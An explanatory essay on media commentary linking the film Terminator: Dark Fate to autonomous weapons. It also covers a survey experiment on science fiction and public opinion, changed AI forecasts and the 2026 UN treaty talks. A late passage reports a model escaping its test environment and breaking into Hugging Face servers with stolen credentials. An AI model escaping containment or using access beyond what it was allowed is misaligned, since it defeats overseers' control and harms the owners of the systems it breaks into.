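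Pereira (2026), in *As 'Terminator 2: Judgment Day' turns 35*, argued that the series should not come back at all. Jackson (2026), in *Linda Hamilton On 'Terminator 7': 'I'm Out'*, reported on 29 October that Hamilton learned of the new film from an interviewer and replied, "I'm out." She was surprised that anyone would make another after the last one had done so badly. If the film is a reboot, Cameron won't need to explain Legion, and the origin story Miller prepared will probably go unused.

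## How did commentators connect the film to autonomous weapons?

Most commentators used the release of *Dark Fate* to discuss autonomous weapons and said little about the film's own AI. Around the time of the release, journalists at the BBC, NBC News and the technology site GeekWire asked AI researchers and other specialists how realistic the film was. Most of the specialists thought a hostile superintelligence was remote or impossible, and some added that much simpler armed machines were a real worry. None of the three articles names Legion or mentions that it was built for cyberwarfare.

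### The articles from the week of release

The researchers in BBC News' *Why Terminator* were mostly unhappy to see the series return. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, said the films did not fit what researchers knew about how AI systems work. He thought superintelligence was very far off, and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook AI Research said of an all-powerful, uncontrollable AI, "that's not going to happen". The BBC's writer compared the films to *Jaws*, which left many people with a fear of sharks that the science did not support.

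Two other people the BBC interviewed saw some use in the film. Joanna Bryson, who led an AI group at the University of Bath, said it was good to get people thinking about the problems of autonomous weapons. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said the film might make people think about what future wars will look like. Each gets only one sentence on the subject, and neither explains what a viewer would learn. Bengio's position was close to theirs, since he wanted people to worry more about how humans abuse AI, and the BBC's examples of such abuse include warfare.

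Sacks discussed autonomous weapons at greater length in *How close is the 'Dark Fate' predicted for humanity*, for NBC News. He spoke to Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, an organiser of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons and had lobbied the United Nations the week before. Wareham said that handing killing over to machines meant "crossing a moral line". Sacks noticed that the campaign's slide presentations often include a still from *The Terminator*. His description of the proposed treaty as a ban on using AI on the battlefield was much too broad, because the campaign opposed autonomous weapons, not AI that plans supply routes or translates radio messages.

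GeekWire's reporter took two specialists to see the film. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and Carissa Schoenick of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence both gave it three stars out of four as an action film. Calo gave it two stars for AI and technology, and Schoenick gave it one.

Calo liked that the Rev-9 arrives in a world already full of cameras, drones, facial recognition and phones that track their owners, because anyone with a bad enough motive could exploit them. But Calo objected that the film treats an evil superintelligence as the same kind of problem as mass surveillance, when it belongs in the same category as time travel, which Calo thought more likely. Schoenick found the idea of robots with motives "pretty silly" and said the film did little to advance the conversation about AI. Both also made fun of the Rev-9's tactics. Calo said no well-trained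 neural network would make such rash decisions, and Schoenick suggested it had been "trained on action films".

Autonomous weapons hardly come up in that conversation, which is mostly about surveillance. The NBC and GeekWire articles are also not fully independent, because each quotes someone from the same institute. Schoenick, who worked there, told GeekWire that AI is a tool that people build, and Oren Etzioni, who ran it, told NBC that AI is a tool "not unlike a pencil".

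### How a target-selecting weapon differs from Legion

The weapons that the campaign opposes pick out a particular vehicle or person and attack without anyone's approval. People still decide whether to fight, where and when to switch the weapon on, and what sort of target it should look for. The weapon doesn't need to be self-aware or even clever, because a camera and a program that recognises shapes might be enough. Legion makes all of these decisions, including whether to go to war.

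Some real systems leave more decisions to people than an autonomous weapon does. Sacks described sentry guns on the South Korean side of the border with North Korea that could detect a soldier trying to cross but needed a human operator's permission to fire. In *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press article carried by Fortune, Kellman and Bahr (2026) described Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says analysts and senior officers independently examine the suggested targets.

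| System | Who finds the target | Who approves the attack | Who decides to go to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean border sentry, as of 2019 | Machine | Human operator | People |
| Lavender | Machine, with human analysts | Officers, according to the Israeli military | People |
| Autonomous weapon | Machine | Nobody, once it is active | People |
| Legion | Machine | Nobody | Legion |

Autonomous weapons also pose different dangers from Legion. Even an obedient weapon can mistake a farmer for a soldier, thousands of copies can make the same mistake, and a commander can use it for a massacre. Wareham's moral objection would still apply to a weapon that worked perfectly, so the case for a treaty doesn't depend on whether anything like Legion is possible.

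But in both cases no person approves the particular attack, and the machine may act too quickly for anyone to stop it. The Rev-9 would count as an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, even though Legion has told it whom to kill. Legion's own opening attack fits the definition less well. The UN talks cover conventional weapons, and a treaty written for drones and guns might not apply to an AI that shuts down power grids without firing a shot.

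### Two opposite complaints

The BBC's researchers and one of NBC's interviewees thought the films did harm, but in opposite ways. The BBC's researchers thought the films made viewers afraid of a machine that nobody knows how to build and drew attention away from what people are already doing with AI. R.P. Eddy, a consultant who had served on the White House National Security Council, told Sacks that the films had made the idea of a killer AI seem "outlandish". Eddy reasoned that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequence, so even a small chance of losing all life on Earth deserves discussion, and that blockbusters make this discussion harder.

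Both complaints include claims about AI and about audiences. Bengio and Grefenstette's technical reasons for their claims about AI were reasonable in 2019 but have held up poorly since. Eddy's multiplication shows that a small risk can matter, but not how large this one is.

Their claims about audiences are harder to judge, because nobody in either article offers any evidence for them. If the BBC's researchers are right, people who watch these films should be more afraid of superintelligence, and if Eddy is right, they should take it less seriously. The films could do both, frightening some viewers and making others, perhaps including officials and scientists, embarrassed to raise a subject that sounds like a film plot. Etzioni compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, the sort of dismissal Eddy had in mind. But Etzioni's reason was the state of the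 technology, and there is no sign that the films led him to dismiss the subject.

### An experiment on "killer robots"

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had already tested whether science fiction affects opinion about autonomous weapons. Critics of the treaty campaign accused it of using pop culture to scare the public. Young and Carpenter write on the politics site Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the stories would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them afterwards. The experiment also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

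Neither the order of the questions nor the label made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Carpenter had concluded from earlier surveys that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

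The experiment is good evidence that a reminder of *The Terminator* does not swing public opinion, but it has limits. Participants did not watch a film, so it could not measure the effect of watching *Dark Fate*. It also could not detect an effect that everyone shares. If almost every American already pictures a metal skeleton on hearing "robot", reminding half of them changes nothing, even if that image has shaped all their views. Causation may also run the other way in the result for fans, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines that kill.

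The experiment was also small enough that it could easily have missed a real shift of three or four percentage points. If the question was yes-or-no and opinion was evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between two halves of 500 people each would be about six points.

Other kinds of framing do seem to change opinion. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a blog post by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in reply to Carpenter, reports that support for autonomous weapons rises when people hear that they are necessary. A government that says its rivals already have such weapons may therefore change opinion more than a film does. But in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that pop culture has "this huge power" over how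 people think. That may be true over decades, but a single survey cannot measure such a slow effect.

These findings bear on only part of the argument about the films. The keenest science fiction viewers were the most worried about autonomous weapons, so the films had not distracted them from this nearer danger or made it seem silly. But Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, not superintelligence, so they did not test Eddy's main worry.

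### What has changed since 2019

Several 2019 judgements about AI's limits are now out of date. The BBC's writer said AI systems struggled to excel at more than one task, and Grefenstette called human-level general AI unrealistic because progress was confined to "very specific skills within controlled domains". A single model can now write software, answer medical questions and prove new theorems. That doesn't make Legion likely, but Grefenstette's reason no longer holds. Reid Simmons, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told NBC that computers were "woefully inadequate" at common sense and could not cope with anything they had not seen before. Today's models still make strange mistakes, but they regularly deal with unfamiliar problems.

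Forecasts have also changed. The earliest date Sacks heard for an AI that surpasses humans and improves itself was 15 years away, or about 2034, and some forecasters now expect one before 2030. Calo's preference for time travel now looks especially doubtful. Bengio's remark that AI could not control even the body of a mouse has held up better, since robots have improved more slowly than software, but that limitation would offer little protection against Legion, which needs no body for its first attack.

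After ChatGPT arrived, Bengio began to take seriously the possibility of losing control of AI, the part of the *Terminator* story he had dismissed. He still worries, as he did in 2019, about people abusing AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI.

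In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr reported that people were calling 22 July "Skynet Day". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, called the event "the first true AI safety incident". Kellman and Bahr added that Skynet "is not at hand", and nothing in their account suggests that the model was trying to hurt anyone.

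The nickname "Skynet" is a little off, because Skynet's first act is to fire nuclear missiles. An AI that breaks into other people's computers is much closer to Legion. Kellman and Bahr retell the plot of *Terminator 2* at some length but, unsurprisingly given how few people saw it, don't mention *Dark Fate*.

AI can now also carry out advanced attacks on test networks. These networks are very different from the world's power grids, but an AI built for cyberwarfare is much less far-fetched than it was when the film came out.

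### Cameron's warnings since 2023

Cameron repeated his 2017 arms-race argument in July 2023, when he told CTV News in *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says* that turning AI into a weapon was "the biggest danger". He added that computers might fight a whole battle too fast for humans to step in and de-escalate.

In August 2025, James Cameron told Rolling Stone that there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people connected AI to weapons, including nuclear weapons. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* quotes his argument that commanders have too little time to decide for anything but a superintelligence to process everything. He expected this to create pressure to hand the decision over. He hoped people would be smart enough to "keep a human in the loop", with a person approving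 each decision, but he pointed out that people are fallible too and that their mistakes have already brought the world close to nuclear war. He also wondered whether superintelligence might solve humanity's other problems, though he said he was not predicting it.

A few months later, Ferguson and Freri reported in *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films* that Cameron called an arms race in which people connect AI to nuclear command "not science fiction anymore". All these warnings describe something like Skynet. Cameron's point about speed applies equally to cyberwarfare, but in these interviews he doesn't mention Legion or attacks on networks, even though he helped write the film about them.

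### Where the UN talks stand

The treaty that Wareham wanted in 2019 still does not exist. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a legally binding deal by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the obvious place to start negotiating one.

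Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in support. The proposal failed, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

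The difference is substantive because states agreed to work out "an instrument" by 2028, but not that it would be legally binding or prohibit anything. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. The two accounts are compatible, since Russia made the final objections and Løvold's complaint about the United States concerns the drafting earlier in the week.

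ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result of the talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Most campaigners saw it that way, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He complained that states had settled for more talks in the fourteenth year of discussions. Activists cited in the report say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

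Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. They could adopt a treaty there without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or any other country that refused to join.
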